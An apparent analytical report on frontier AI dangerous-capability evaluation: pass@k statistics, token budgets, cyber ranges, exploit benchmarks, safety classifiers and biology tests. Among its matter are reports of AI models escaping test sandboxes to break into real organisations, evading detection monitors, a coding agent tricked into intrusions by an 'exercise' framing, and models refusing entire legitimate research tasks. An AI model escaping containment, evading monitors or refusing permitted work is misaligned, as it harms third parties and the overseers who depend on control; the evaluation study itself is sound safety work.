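These figures assume that the model has the same chance on every task. Suppose instead that it has a 10% chance on half the tasks and no chance on the rest. Its average score on one attempt is still 5%, but extra attempts now add less:

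| Attempts per task | 5% chance on every task | 10% chance on half, 0% on half |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 5% |
| 5 | 23% | 20% |
| 12 | 46% | 36% |
| 50 | 92% | 50% |

In the second case, no number of attempts can raise the score above 50%. A tester therefore has to calculate pass@k for each task and then average the results, rather than put the average score into the formula.

In an older, small-scale example from *FrontierMath Tier 4*, Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, ran GPT-5 Pro twice on 48 very hard mathematics problems, using a different setup each time. The model solved six problems in each run and eight different problems across both. With an equal chance of solving every problem, it would have solved about 11 across the two runs.

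Testers don't know p, so they have to estimate pass@k from a limited number of runs. Suppose a task has n recorded runs, of which c succeeded. Putting c/n into the formula as p gives an answer that is too low on average. It is better to imagine drawing k of the recorded runs at random. There are C(n, k) ways to choose k runs from n, and C(n − c, k) of these choices contain only failures, so the estimate is:

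1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

This estimate is unbiased because any k of the runs are a fair sample of k attempts. With 3 successes in 10 runs, for example, 35 of the 120 ways to choose three runs contain only failures, so the estimate of pass@3 is about 71%, compared with 66% from the simpler method.

The estimator doesn't work for more attempts (k) than the tester ran (n), and if every run failed, it gives zero for every k up to n. A model that succeeds on 5% of attempts fails all of ten runs about 60% of the time. The tester would then report zero, although someone with fifty attempts would have a 92% chance of at least one success.

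### One long run or ten short ones?

In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) ran six models from Anthropic and OpenAI with one simple scaffold. They then used the records to compare two ways of using the same amount of computation: a single long run, or ten runs each cut off at a tenth of the tokens.

| Benchmark | Type of task | One long run | At least one of ten short runs |
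|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam | Expert knowledge questions | 41.7% | 60.6% |
| HealthBench | Medical conversations | 50.1% | 78.4% |
| TerminalBench | Command-line tasks | 65.7% | 72.0% |
| FrontierMath | Advanced mathematics | 62.5% | 65.3% |
| SWE-Bench Pro | Software faults | 67.3% | 70.1% |

Repeated attempts helped most on questions that the model answers without tools. The other tasks take many steps, so a run that is too short fails no matter how often the tester repeats it. On SWE-Bench Pro, ten short runs beat one long run only when the total budget reached 23 to 30 million tokens.

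Newer models generally gained less from splitting the budget across several attempts. On FrontierMath, GPT-5.2, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 all did worse with ten short runs than with one long run, although the test had only twelve problems. Testers who copy the number of attempts from an older evaluation may therefore use their budget poorly.

The right-hand column counts a task as solved if any of the ten short runs succeeded, which also assumes a perfect verifier to identify the successful run. The models could also submit several answers within each run, and in half the runs McFadyen and colleagues told the model whether each answer was correct. On Humanity's Last Exam, further answers added 25.2 points with this feedback and 9.3 without it. On SWE-Bench Pro, they added 16.0 points with feedback and 12.7 without it. The gap was probably smaller there because a coding agent can run some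 tests of its own.

Even the scores without feedback are generous, because they count the best answer the model submitted. When the researchers counted only the first or last answer, scores fell on most benchmarks. They fell most on HealthBench, where models found a good answer and then replaced it with a worse one. In a small pilot, using a model to pick the best answer recovered much of the loss on some benchmarks, so an imperfect verifier can still be useful.

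### The Last Ones

UK AISI built a simulated company network called "The Last Ones" to test whether a model can carry out a whole cyber attack. The network has about 20 machines in four sections. According to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*, the agent starts with no login details and has to find weaknesses, steal credentials and reach a protected database. AISI divides the attack into 32 steps and estimates that a human expert would need 20 hours.

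In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to finish the attack, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*. It finished in 3 of 10 runs and averaged 22 steps, while the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16. In May, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported 6 completions in 10 runs for a newer version of Mythos Preview and 3 in 10 for GPT-5.5. By the estimator above, someone with three attempts would have about a 71% chance of completing the attack at least once with the first version of Mythos Preview and 97% with the second.

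These results depend on a budget of 100 million tokens per run. AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports that no model completed the range with less than 30 million, so a test that stopped at 10 million would have recorded no completions. McFadyen and colleagues found that three of the five models they examined on the range were still completing more steps at 100 million. The oldest, Claude Sonnet 4.5, had stalled early. The newer version of Mythos Preview had levelled off near the maximum number of steps, whereas AISI had expected the first version to keep improving beyond the token limit.

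Such runs are cheap for a serious attacker. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from July, puts a 100-million-token run at about $85 for Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 for GLM-5.2 and $1.19 for DeepSeek V4-Pro. Anyone can download the weights of the last two models. GLM-5.2 got as far as Opus 4.5, while DeepSeek V4-Pro did worse than Sonnet 4.5. An attacker could run DeepSeek V4-Pro about 71 times for the price of one Opus run, but that would achieve little if it got stuck at the same step every time.

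AISI has since built a harder range, Zero Energy, with stronger security and no deliberately planted route in. According to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol never solved it, but GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded every time they finished a run. GPT-6.2 Astra made 12 attempts, and the fastest took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*.

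The median run took 15.4 hours, used 73.1 million tokens and cost $168. A 50-million-token limit would therefore have made at least half of the successful runs fail. The range was easier than AISI intended, because a configuration error let the models reach protected services without first breaking into the outer machines. It also had no human defenders. AISI still calls the results "a floor, not a ceiling", according to The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026), and expects that better scaffolds, bigger budgets or human help could improve them.

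### What a budget limit hides

If a model's score is still rising when the token budget runs out, some of the failed runs would probably have succeeded with more tokens. The score is then a lower bound on what the model can do with that scaffold. The tester doesn't know how much higher the score would go, because it might level off just after the limit or keep rising for a long time.

AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* reports that the success rate on AISI's shorter hacking exercises rises roughly with the logarithm of the token budget, so each doubling of the budget adds about the same number of percentage points. In AISI's example, a model that solves 5% of tasks with 2 million tokens might solve 30% with 50 million. That is about 5.4 points per doubling, so going from 50 to 100 million would add another 5 points or so if the trend continued. About 8% of AISI's tasks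 went unsolved until the budget rose from 10 to 50 million tokens.

McFadyen and colleagues check for a plateau by comparing a model's score at the token limit with its score at half the limit. For example, a model that solves 40% of tasks with 25 million tokens and 43% with 50 million gains three percentage points per doubling, or about 10 per tenfold increase. The researchers treat a curve as flat only if the gain is below 1 point per tenfold increase. By this standard, all ten models they examined on the hacking exercises were still improving at 50 million tokens.

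If performance stops improving as the token budget grows, the model may have reached its limit, but it may also have hit a cap on turns or be using a scaffold that loses its earlier work. In the last two cases, more tokens would not help until someone fixed the setup, so a flat curve does not establish an upper bound on the model's capability.

A token limit also affects long tasks much more than short ones. AISI finds that the number of tokens an agent needs rises roughly in proportion to the time a skilled person would take. A one-minute task takes thousands of tokens, an hour's work takes millions, and a week's work takes billions. Agents are therefore most likely to run out of tokens on the longest tasks, which may be the ones that matter most in a dangerous capability test. When AISI raised the limit from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens, its estimate of the length of hacking task that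 the best recent models complete 80% of the time rose from about 2 hours to 14.

Raising the token limit helps much more on some benchmarks than on others. In the study by McFadyen and colleagues, raising it from 1 to 10 million tokens added 11.7 points on FrontierMath. On SWE-Bench Pro, where testers already allow up to about 16 million, raising it to 30 million added only 0.3 points. HealthBench also gained only 0.3 points, although the limit rose from 16,000 tokens to 10 million.

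AISI and the security firm Irregular also look at the cost per success, which is the cost of all attempts divided by the number that succeed. This is high when the budget per run is very small, because almost no attempts succeed. It falls as the budget grows, then rises again when the extra tokens mostly go to runs that have already gone wrong. An economical attacker would choose the budget with the lowest cost per success, but one with plenty of money might spend much more per run to reach the hardest targets.

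### Erdős problems

Mathematical proofs are well suited to repeated attempts, because a computer can check any proof written in the programming language Lean. In *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom collected 68 conjectures connected with the mathematician Paul Erdős that were still open in August 2026. They gave each of five models one attempt at each conjecture, with limits of $300 and 72 hours. A pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra settled two conjectures, and the other models settled none.

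The researchers then made further attempts with Astra, using larger budgets and varying the agent's setup. Across all attempts it settled five:

| Conjecture | Successful attempts | Cost of each success |
|---|---|---|
| No. 74 | 6 of 6 | $47 to $271 |
| No. 126 | 4 of 4 | $154 to $249 |
| No. 1 | 2 of 4 | $405 and $1,384 |
| No. 548 | 1 of 3 | $363 |
| No. 571 | 1 of 3 | $617 |
| 56 others | 0 of 172 | – |

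The model's chances clearly differed between conjectures, so putting its 3% score into the pass@k formula would be a mistake. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) reports that all attempts together cost over $220,000, compared with roughly $20,000 for the benchmark run. That is about $10,000 per settled conjecture in the benchmark run and at least $44,000 overall. Epoch AI stresses that the five conjectures settled overall are not a benchmark score, because the conditions varied.

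The three additional conjectures also show why the effects of more attempts and longer attempts are hard to separate. Every success on them cost more than $300, so repeating the test with its original limit might have produced none of these successes.

One of the three came from an accounting error. Astra had no published price yet, so the software charged it at GPT-5.6 Sol's rates, which were about half the price OpenAI later set. This let attempts continue past $300, and those that reached the software's limit had actually cost between $545 and $572. One attempt disproved conjecture 1 before reaching that limit, at a cost of $405. Adamczewski and Bloom left it out of the score, but they note that the correction is imperfect because the model was working from an overstated remaining budget and may have paced its work differently.

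Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) reports that 17 of the 68 problems had known solutions by 29 October, many of them from a large release of proofs by OpenAI. At least five of the new solutions must be to problems that Astra had failed at least twice. Other models or people may have found those solutions, so they don't show that Astra would have solved these problems with more attempts.

### When retries help an attacker

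A high pass@k matters to a real attacker if success is easy to recognise, failure costs little and nobody notices the attempts. Someone testing an exploit (code that takes advantage of a flaw) on their own copy of a program meets all three conditions, because the exploit works or fails within seconds, another attempt costs a few dollars, and no defender is watching.

Attacking a live network is riskier. Suppose each attempt has a 5% chance of success and a 10% chance that defenders notice and lock the attacker out for good. Twelve attempts then give about a 29% chance of success, compared with 46% if there were no risk of being locked out, and even unlimited attempts give only a one-in-three chance. The Last Ones had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alerts, so its completion rates are a poor guide to how well repeated attacks would work on a well-defended company.

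Attempts on a real target may not be independent. RAND's *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* describes a model that built on progress another model had already made on the same system, which saved time and money. After a failed attack, the next attempt may have a better chance than the first if the defenders don't clean up properly, or no chance if they repair the weakness.

Laboratory work gives an attacker few of these advantages. Suppose a model writes instructions for a procedure that takes three weeks, and each version has a 5% chance of working. Twelve versions give the same 46% chance of at least one success in theory, but trying them one after another takes 36 weeks. Each failure uses up materials, and the person may not know whether the instructions or their own technique caused it. AISI suggests that extra computation may help less where feedback is absent, delayed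 or noisy, although its evidence comes mostly from software, cyber and mathematics tasks.

The model could also compare the twelve versions and recommend one before anyone enters the laboratory. The user would then depend on that choice. A biology test that counts a question as solved when any of twelve answers is right doesn't measure how well the model chooses, so it can overstate the help a user would get. The tester could instead score only the answer the model recommends.

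## Which tools do models get in cyber tests?

In a cyber test, the environment gives the model tools and a practice target, usually inside a sandbox. Without these, large budgets and repeated attempts would not help the model.

### What each tool adds

| Part of the environment | What the model can do with it | What happens without it |
|---|---|---|
| Command line | Look around a computer, start programs and read their output | The model guesses what is on the machine |
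| Code execution | Run what it has written and correct it from the errors | It submits untested code |
| Security software | Watch a program from the inside while it runs, or study one whose source code is missing | It has to work out the program's behaviour by reasoning |
| Code editor | Change a few lines in a large project | It rewrites whole files and makes more slips |
| Simulated network | Move between machines and live with the results of earlier steps | It describes a plan that nobody carries out |
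| Notes or memory | Keep findings after the record outgrows the context limit | It rediscovers them or loses them |
| Internet access | Look up documentation and recent flaws, and download software | It relies on its training data |

A model with a command line can edit files and keep notes without separate tools, but it still needs a second machine if it is to attack one, and a connection if it is to use the internet.

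Internet access is the hardest tool to provide safely. In July 2026, Anthropic disclosed that Claude models had reached the internet during cyber tests and broken into three organisations' systems (*Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*).

The Last Ones had no active defenders, but some of Irregular's exercises require the model to avoid detection by monitoring tools. In Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, the model succeeded every time at simulated network attacks and at finding and exploiting flaws, but only 52% of the time at avoiding detection, compared with 51% for the older GPT-5.6 Sol. Avoiding detection was the only one of the three skills that barely improved, and a test without monitoring would not have measured it.

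### From hidden flags to real software

In a capture-the-flag exercise, the model has to get into a server and find a hidden piece of text, the flag. Shanghai AI Lab used these exercises alongside tests of autonomous attacks in *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025), and none of the 18 models it tested crossed the lab's early-warning line for cyber offence. OpenAI's *Strengthening cyber resilience as AI capabilities advance* (2025) reports that scores on capture-the-flag exercises rose from 27% for GPT-5 in August 2025 to 76% for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November.

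By September 2026, OpenAI had retired its own capture-the-flag set because its models had saturated it. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), which describes the model's tests and safeguards, relies on harder tests. The table shows the main ones, including two that Irregular ran.

| Test | What the model gets | Attempts and limits | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench | 41 known flaws in a browser component, with source code, the official fix and debugging tools | Five attempts, results combined | 100% | – |
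| ExploitGym | 869 known flaws, with source code and an input that triggers each; offline | Token cap, no time limit | 42.4% | – |
| SRE-Bench | 262 compiled programs without source code | Best of four attempts | 99.2% | 68.7% |
| Sandbox Bench | 22 challenges modelled on parts of OpenAI's own systems, with source code | – | 10 solved | 1 solved |
| FrontierCyber (Irregular) | 226 goals on real software and hardware, with no planted flaws; no public internet | – | 86 solved | 34 solved |
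| CyScenarioBench (Irregular) | 10 attacks with many stages; no public internet | Average over attempts | 59% | 27% |

The ExploitGym figure for Astra comes from The Insider's *OpenAI выпустила ИИ-модель для кибербезопасности GPT-6 Cyber*.

Astra's scores on ExploitBench and ExploitGym are far apart partly because the two tests count different things. ExploitBench gives full credit for a flaw if the model runs its own code on the target in any of its five attempts. A model that succeeded in half its attempts at each flaw would get full credit for about 97% of the flaws, so a score of 100% doesn't mean that Astra's individual attempts were reliable.

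ExploitBench also accepts exploits that use a different flaw from the one assigned. In one case, Astra failed to exploit the flaw it had been given, remembered another published flaw, and used that instead. On ExploitGym, an AI judge would have rejected this, because an exploit has to use the intended flaw. That rule may understate what the model could achieve, since an attacker wouldn't care which flaw worked. But it gives a cleaner measure of whether the model can exploit a flaw it hasn't memorised.

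OpenAI suspected that such memories had inflated the perfect score, so it compiled a second set of 20 flaws in the same component, all disclosed after Astra's training data ended. Astra did much better than Sol on these too, and used far fewer tokens. It also found and used two zero-days, flaws that the software's makers don't know about.

OpenAI ran an updated version of ExploitGym that keeps the model offline and stops it from installing software during a run. These limits make it harder for the model to cheat or escape from the sandbox. But nearly every attacker has internet access and can install software, and OpenAI reports no score with both allowed, so readers can't tell how much the limits lowered the result.

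Scoring software can also lower scores. In SEC-bench Pro, models look for 183 flaws in browser components. OpenAI found that the public scoring program couldn't reliably trace a crash to the right flaw, which capped scores. OpenAI added a second agent that reviews each attempt and checks whether repairing the suspected code stops the crash.

### Anthropic's tests

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 covers similar skills, tested with ExploitBench, ExploitGym, OSS-Fuzz and Firefox 147. In OSS-Fuzz, the model gets no guidance on where to look for flaws. According to a summary of Anthropic's figures by the security vendor NeuralTrust, Claude Opus 5 had at least some success on 79.4% of the targets, compared with about 80% for Mythos 5 and 38.5% for Opus 4.8. However, Opus 5 produced fewer complete exploits than Mythos 5. Anthropic also describes Opus 5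 as substantially behind Mythos 5 at exploiting flaws, despite its progress in finding them.

*Firefox 147*, a summary of Anthropic's setup, describes a test in which the model starts with 50 groups of crashes that Opus 4.6 had already found. The model works in a container with Firefox's JavaScript engine, which runs code from websites, and gets five attempts at each group. The container leaves out the browser's own sandbox and other layers of defence. A success therefore shows that the model can write an exploit for the engine, but an attacker would still have to get past those defences.

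The choice of test can also change how two models compare. In Anthropic's newer CVE Rediscovery test, models try to find 1,829 flaws that others have already published. Mythos 5.2 found 89.6% of them and Opus 5.5 found 81.3%, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). But Mediasat's *Anthropic launches Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 AI models* (2026) cites a footnote where Anthropic says the two models are roughly equal on its other cyber evaluations.

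### Were the safety classifiers off?

A safety classifier is a separate program that screens requests and answers and blocks those it classifies as dangerous. Leaving it on can invalidate a capability test by blocking the requests or answers being tested.

In each pair of Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models, both models have the same weights and only the safeguards differ. When Fable 5's classifiers detect a cyber request, the older Opus 4.8 answers instead. Anthropic acknowledges that Fable 5 therefore performs much like Opus 4.8 on cyber tests. Going by the OSS-Fuzz figures, a tester who used Fable 5 might have measured about 40%, even though the same underlying model reaches about 80% as Mythos 5.

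*Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems* describes independent evaluations in which the system refused some prompts or sent them to Opus 4.8. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, recorded the switch in a separate log event, which a tester could easily overlook.

Anthropic avoids the problem in its own tests by using Mythos to measure underlying capability and stating which version it tested. It disabled Opus 5.5's safeguards for the CVE comparison. In *Assessing GPT-5.6 Sol Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*, Irregular tested the model without the cyber safeguards that OpenAI uses in its products.

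A model can still refuse requests after the classifiers are turned off. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) describes two levels of access that OpenAI offers vetted security teams. Daybreak Blue provides GPT-5.6 Sol without its system-level cyber guardrails, and Daybreak Red provides GPT-5.6-Cyber, a version trained further for security work. eSecurity Planet's *OpenAI Launches GPT-5.6-Cyber for Advanced Defensive Security Testing* reports that, on one set of advanced cyber requests, Sol with Daybreak Blue access completed 2% and GPT-5.6-Cyber completed 95%. Most of that gap presumably comes from refusals.

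This matters for Astra because the test results OpenAI published on 1 September reflect Daybreak Blue access. OpenAI reports scores from a helpful-only version in the biology part of Astra's system card, but the cyber part doesn't mention one. In November, OpenAI released GPT-6 Cyber, a version of Astra trained for security work, which scored 48.5% on ExploitGym, about 6 points more than Astra. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Cyber found 81 Firefox flaws earlier AI testing missed* (2026), GPT-6 Cyber also did better on most tasks that Astra attempted without refusing. So refusals explain only part of the difference, and the training probably also added skill.

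Six points did not change the rating of a model already at OpenAI's highest level, but they could have mattered for a model just below that level.

### What outside builders use

DARPA, a research agency of the US defence department, ran the AI Cyber Challenge, a contest that ended in 2025. Teams built systems to find and repair flaws in open-source software without human help. The finalists combined language models with older tools such as fuzzers, which feed a program many unusual inputs until it crashes. Commercial penetration-testing agents, which companies use to probe their own networks, typically add scanners and a separate step that confirms each finding.

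Provider tests now include many similar components. In its most demanding tests of Astra, OpenAI used its standard Codex agent with web access and up to 64 subagents (copies of the model that work on parts of the task). The agent also had source code, debuggers and disassemblers, which turn compiled programs into readable instructions. OpenAI doesn't say whether it also supplied a fuzzer, but a model this capable could write one.

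Using Codex fits the Code's rule on expected use, because customers run Astra in the same agent. General coding agents can also be misused. Mediasat reports that criminals used one, Cursor, to break into seven companies in August 2026, after presenting the intrusion to it as an exercise.

It is less clear whether Codex meets OpenAI's promise to use the best scaffolds available. Booz Allen's attack harness raised a mid-ranked model's performance close to that of Anthropic's Mythos, which suggests that a specialised scaffold can help a lot. OpenAI says it tried various scaffolds and prompts "where relevant", but it doesn't name the ones it rejected.

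Irregular comes closer to a systematic search. For GPT-5.6 Sol, it ran FrontierCyber with more than one scaffold and reported the success rate of the best one. Other evaluators could easily do the same. However, Irregular published only the best scaffold's rates, so outsiders can't see how much the choice of scaffold mattered.

Customers can already use far more computation than OpenAI's limit of 64 agents allowed. According to Mediasat, one Anthropic engineer had Fable 5.2 coordinate more than 1,000 subagents for eight days to build a prototype operating system. That was a harmless coding project with a different company's model, and 1,000 agents may not find flaws much faster than 64.

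OpenAI also left out human direction. Its experts could only supervise Astra for safety and check its results. OpenAI notes that in most security research with AI agents, an experienced person suggests ideas, points the agent at promising parts of the program and keeps it out of dead ends. Excluding this help is right for testing whether a model can work alone, but a model working alone is weaker than one directed by a skilled criminal. The Code requires signatories to match misuse actors, and some of them will have that skill.

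Outside firms may also have more realistic targets. Dragos, which protects industrial systems, put a model on a mock power-plant network and told it almost nothing. According to Help Net Security, Dragos's chief AI officer said the model distinguished the industrial equipment from office machines and found two zero-days in engineering software. He did not give the number of attempts or the success rate.

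### Nobody has published the obvious experiment

OpenAI's card for Astra shows how scores on several tests change with reasoning effort or the number of tokens, while the tools stay the same. It does not compare one model's results on the same targets with and without a cyber tool, which would measure what the tool contributes.

Irregular's two reports on GPT-5.6 Sol show why a controlled comparison is necessary. Sol solved 19 of 197 FrontierCyber challenges (about 10%) in the first report and 34 of 226 (15%) in the second. But its average success rate at finding and exploiting flaws in Irregular's shorter exercises fell from 91% to 85%. The set of FrontierCyber challenges had changed, and the scaffold or chance may also have affected the results. Comparing Astra's 86 of 226 with the older Sol result would have overstated the gap between the models.

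Even a small experiment could be useful. A provider could run 50 exercises ten times each with the full set of tools, then remove the disassembler, notes and internet access one at a time and repeat the runs. Removing a tool from a full set is more informative than adding it to a bare setup, because some tools only help in combination. Outside evaluators, who usually have less time with the model, could also use the results to see which tools they must include.

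### How Astra reached the Critical level

OpenAI announced on 7 August that it could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical level for cybersecurity. *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) attributes this to internal evaluations over the previous few days and to expert assessments. OpenAI confirmed the Critical rating on 1 September.

To meet the threshold, a model must either find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems without human intervention, or devise and carry out a new kind of attack on well-protected targets from start to finish, given only a general goal. OpenAI says Astra can do the first "with the right tools and access", so the rating describes what the model can do with a capable setup.

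The automated tests support that rating only indirectly. Most of them use known flaws, and memory probably contributed to the perfect score on ExploitBench. The tests that OpenAI's experts supervised provide more direct evidence. In those tests, Astra had to find and exploit unknown flaws in a widely used browser and an operating system's kernel (its core).

Astra produced a working browser exploit after 29 hours. The experts then discovered that the browser version they had supplied lacked some of the official release's protections, so they asked Astra to adapt its exploit to that release, which took another 12 hours. Astra also went from an ordinary user's rights on the operating system to full control within 12 hours.

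These times show how much the decision depended on the setup. Stopping the test after 24 hours would have led to a recorded failure on the browser, and using only the first version would have led to a recorded success against an easier target than the real one.

Irregular's results look less alarming. Astra solved 63% of the easy FrontierCyber challenges, 30% of the medium ones and 39% of the hard ones, but none of the seven in the top category. Irregular observed no successful attack on a fully hardened target. One attack succeeded with the browser's content sandbox switched off, so a complete attack would have needed a further step.

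The different setups may explain part of the disagreement. Irregular's environments had no public internet access, while OpenAI's agent could search the web and divide the work among 64 subagents. The targets also differed, and the two organisations may define "hardened" differently. Running OpenAI's setup on Irregular's hardest challenges would help separate these explanations.

Someone could object that one browser and one operating system are not "many" critical systems, and OpenAI doesn't explain how many it takes to meet the threshold. OpenAI could cite the zero-days that Astra found in other widely used software during Irregular's tests, although those targets were not fully hardened. OpenAI's accounts of the operating-system test also differ on how many flaws Astra used. On 1 September, OpenAI wrote that Astra had combined several, but according to the system card two days later, the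 final exploit used one.

The condition about human intervention is also debatable, because people noticed that the browser version was wrong and sent the model back to work. They told it which target to attack but not how, which seems consistent with the rule. But in a real attack, someone would have to choose the right target, or the agent would have to notice the mistake itself.

These doubts matter less when the decision is to add safeguards. OpenAI tightened its controls when Critical capability was only a possibility, and delayed parts of Astra's development and release. If Astra had failed the same tests, a decision not to add safeguards would have been harder to justify, because OpenAI calls its results a lower bound and says that longer runs, different scaffolds and further fine-tuning, among other things, could reveal more capability.

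## Which tools do models get in biological and chemical tests?

Testers can run almost every step of a cyber attack in a sandbox, but a biological or chemical attack also requires materials, equipment and practical skill, and no ethical test can include every step. Testers therefore ask the model written questions, give it software and a harmless task, or watch people try laboratory work with the model's help.

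### What each tool does

| Tool | What the model can do with it | What the tool provides |
|---|---|---|
| Literature search | Find papers and check its memory against them | Knowledge |
| Databases | Look up known sequences, structures and properties | Knowledge |
| Code execution | Analyse data and train small prediction programs | Computation |
| Sequence analysis | Compare stretches of DNA or protein | Computation |
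| Biological design models | Predict how a protein will fold or behave, or propose new ones | Computation |
| Chemistry software | Estimate a molecule's properties or plan how to make it | Computation |
| Link to an automated laboratory | Send instructions to robots that handle liquids | Physical action |

Search tools and databases can supply facts that the model fails to recall or that were missing from its training data. Computational tools can produce results that the model could not reach by reasoning, such as predictions for thousands of protein variants. But a prediction may be wrong, and only laboratory tests can show whether a design works.

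### Written questions

OpenAI uses four sets of questions to judge whether a model reaches its High level, at which it could give novices meaningful help in creating known threats. The company believes one of the main obstacles for novices is a lack of laboratory skill, especially tacit knowledge, which people learn by doing and seldom write down. Many of the questions are therefore about how to fix an experiment that went wrong. The table shows GPT-6 Astra's results. The bar is roughly the score of a strong human expert, except on the tacit knowledge set, where it is the score of the experts' most common answers.

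| Question set | Questions | Bar | Astra | Astra, with refusals counted as correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virology troubleshooting, with images | 322 | 31% | 55.8% | 63.1% |
| Errors in published protocols | 108 | 54% | 41.4% | 45.4% |
| Tacit knowledge | 60 | 80% | 63.3% | 90.0% |
| Errors in unpublished protocols | 156 | 36.4% | 48.4% | 63.5% |

OpenAI treats Astra as High because it passed three of the four bars, although it passed the one for tacit knowledge only with refusals counted as correct. GPT-Rosalind-6, a version of Astra for approved life-science organisations, has the same weights but refuses less, and OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind-6 System Card Addendum* (2026) lists the same kinds of tests for it. According to Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó una IA para biología que responde más consultas de riesgo* (2026), Astra refused 29.2% of the tacit knowledge questions and Rosalind refused 9.4%.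 Rosalind answered 78.3% correctly, or 85.0% with refusals counted as correct. Astra's adjusted score of 90% therefore probably overstates its knowledge a little, but its unadjusted score of 63.3% is much too low.

A mistake in another test allows a rare comparison of one model with and without a tool. SecureBio, a non-profit that studies biological risks, tested Astra on a set of biology questions with web search, while the other models in the comparison had no search. Infobae reports that OpenAI corrected Astra's score from 61.6% to 59.2%. Search therefore added about 2.4 points, though it could add far more on questions whose answers are in published papers.

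DualChem applies the same method to chemistry knowledge with both peaceful and harmful uses. The company Scale AI built the set of 600 questions with CAISSI, a US government centre for AI standards, and keeps the questions private so that models can't learn the answers. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* reports that about 30 models averaged roughly 50%, and the best reached about 67%. Models usually answered even when they recognised that a question could have a harmful use.

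Scale's research lead told FedScoop that the company wanted to know how much help a novice could get from a model alone. A score of 67% doesn't show this, because a novice may be unable to tell which third of the answers is wrong and might have found many of the correct ones with a search engine. Question sets show what a model knows and allow many models to be compared with little effort, but they don't test whether anyone can use the answers.

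Chemistry gets less attention than biology in the companies' own tests. OpenAI concentrates on biology, where it considers the potential harm greater, and uses those results to set one rating for both fields. It could therefore miss a model that was unusually good at chemistry. Anthropic had chemists try Claude Mythos 5.1. Two rated its help as comparable to a knowledgeable expert's, and a third gave it zero out of four. Neither company's card for these models reports an automated test of the model using chemistry software.

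### Agents that run biology software

In an agent test, the model does part of the work itself. Anthropic gave Mythos 5.1 a set of RNA sequences with a measured score for each, but did not explain what the scores meant. The model had to predict the scores of other sequences and design new ones that would score highly. It had scientific Python libraries, a graphics processor, two hours of tool use, a million tokens and eight attempts. Its average result beat at least three quarters of the 57 specialists who took the same test. Anthropic concludes that the model matches the top of the US labour market on this kind of task.

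Anthropic then gave the model eight graded reports from an older model's attempts, and its results improved on every measure. However, Anthropic also raised the limits to 24 hours and two million tokens, so it's unclear how much of the improvement came from the reports.

OpenAI's tests for its Critical level measure whether a model could help an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat. Astra had to predict the results of four harmless experiments and fell short of the threshold on all of them. It had Python, sequence analysis and three families of biological models in one test, which was about how viruses that infect bacteria evolve. Astra scored 13.1 on this test and a helpful-only version scored 12.6. Lower scores are better, and the threshold was 9.4.

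OpenAI argues that low scores on one of these constrained tasks may indicate that Critical capabilities are limited, because open-ended design is harder. That inference depends on the quality of the setup, and OpenAI does not report how the scores change when it adds or removes a biological tool. It also says the thresholds are difficult to set, and it chose them partly by surveying 14 outside experts.

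Some public benchmarks test whether models can operate specialised software. *Agentic BAIM-LLM Evaluation (ABLE)* (Cai, Jeyapragasan and colleagues, 2026) divided a protein design project into a planning task and eight practical steps, and ran each of 15 models ten times per task. The models could search the web, and on some steps they also had a standard biology library or a protein design program. Seven models, including most of the newer ones from Anthropic and OpenAI, refused every task, so Claude Sonnet 4, from 2025, was among the top scorers.

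Gemini 3 Pro was the only model to complete every practical step perfectly at least once. Multiplying its success rates gives about a 3% chance of completing all eight steps in a row. The testers supplied correct results from earlier steps where the model needed them, which is one reason this estimate may be too high. The model did worst on two steps that required biological judgement, and it handled the design program perfectly in half its runs.

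Eleven human specialists did three of the tasks. They averaged 0.55 out of 1 on planning, compared with 0.88 for Gemini 3 Pro. On choosing between finished designs, they averaged 0.70, compared with Gemini's 0.92. They scored higher than Gemini on running the design program, with 0.86 to its 0.76.

The open-weight model DeepSeek V3.2 scored only 0.29 at running the program, largely because it often stopped before using any tool. It averaged 0.97 in the runs where it continued. Kimi K2 scored 0.48 overall and 0.96 in the runs where it continued. The higher averages come from only about three runs for DeepSeek V3.2 and five for Kimi K2, but telling the models to keep going might have recovered much of the difference. A tester who looked only at the overall averages could have concluded that these models can't operate the software.

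### Same prediction task, different tools

Anthropic and OpenAI both use a test from the biotechnology company Dyno Therapeutics. The model has to predict whether altered versions of a harmless virus shell, used in gene therapy, will assemble properly. The two companies provide quite different setups:

| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Labelled examples of this shell | None | 5,000 |
| Protein language model | Depends on the condition | Its numerical descriptions of the sequences |
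| Internet | No | Web search |
| Hardware | One powerful graphics processor | Ordinary processor |
| Standard for a notable result | Better than simple use of a protein language model | 0.600, where simple use of such a model scores 0.288 |
| Result | Mythos 5.1 passed | Astra scored 0.528 and did not pass |

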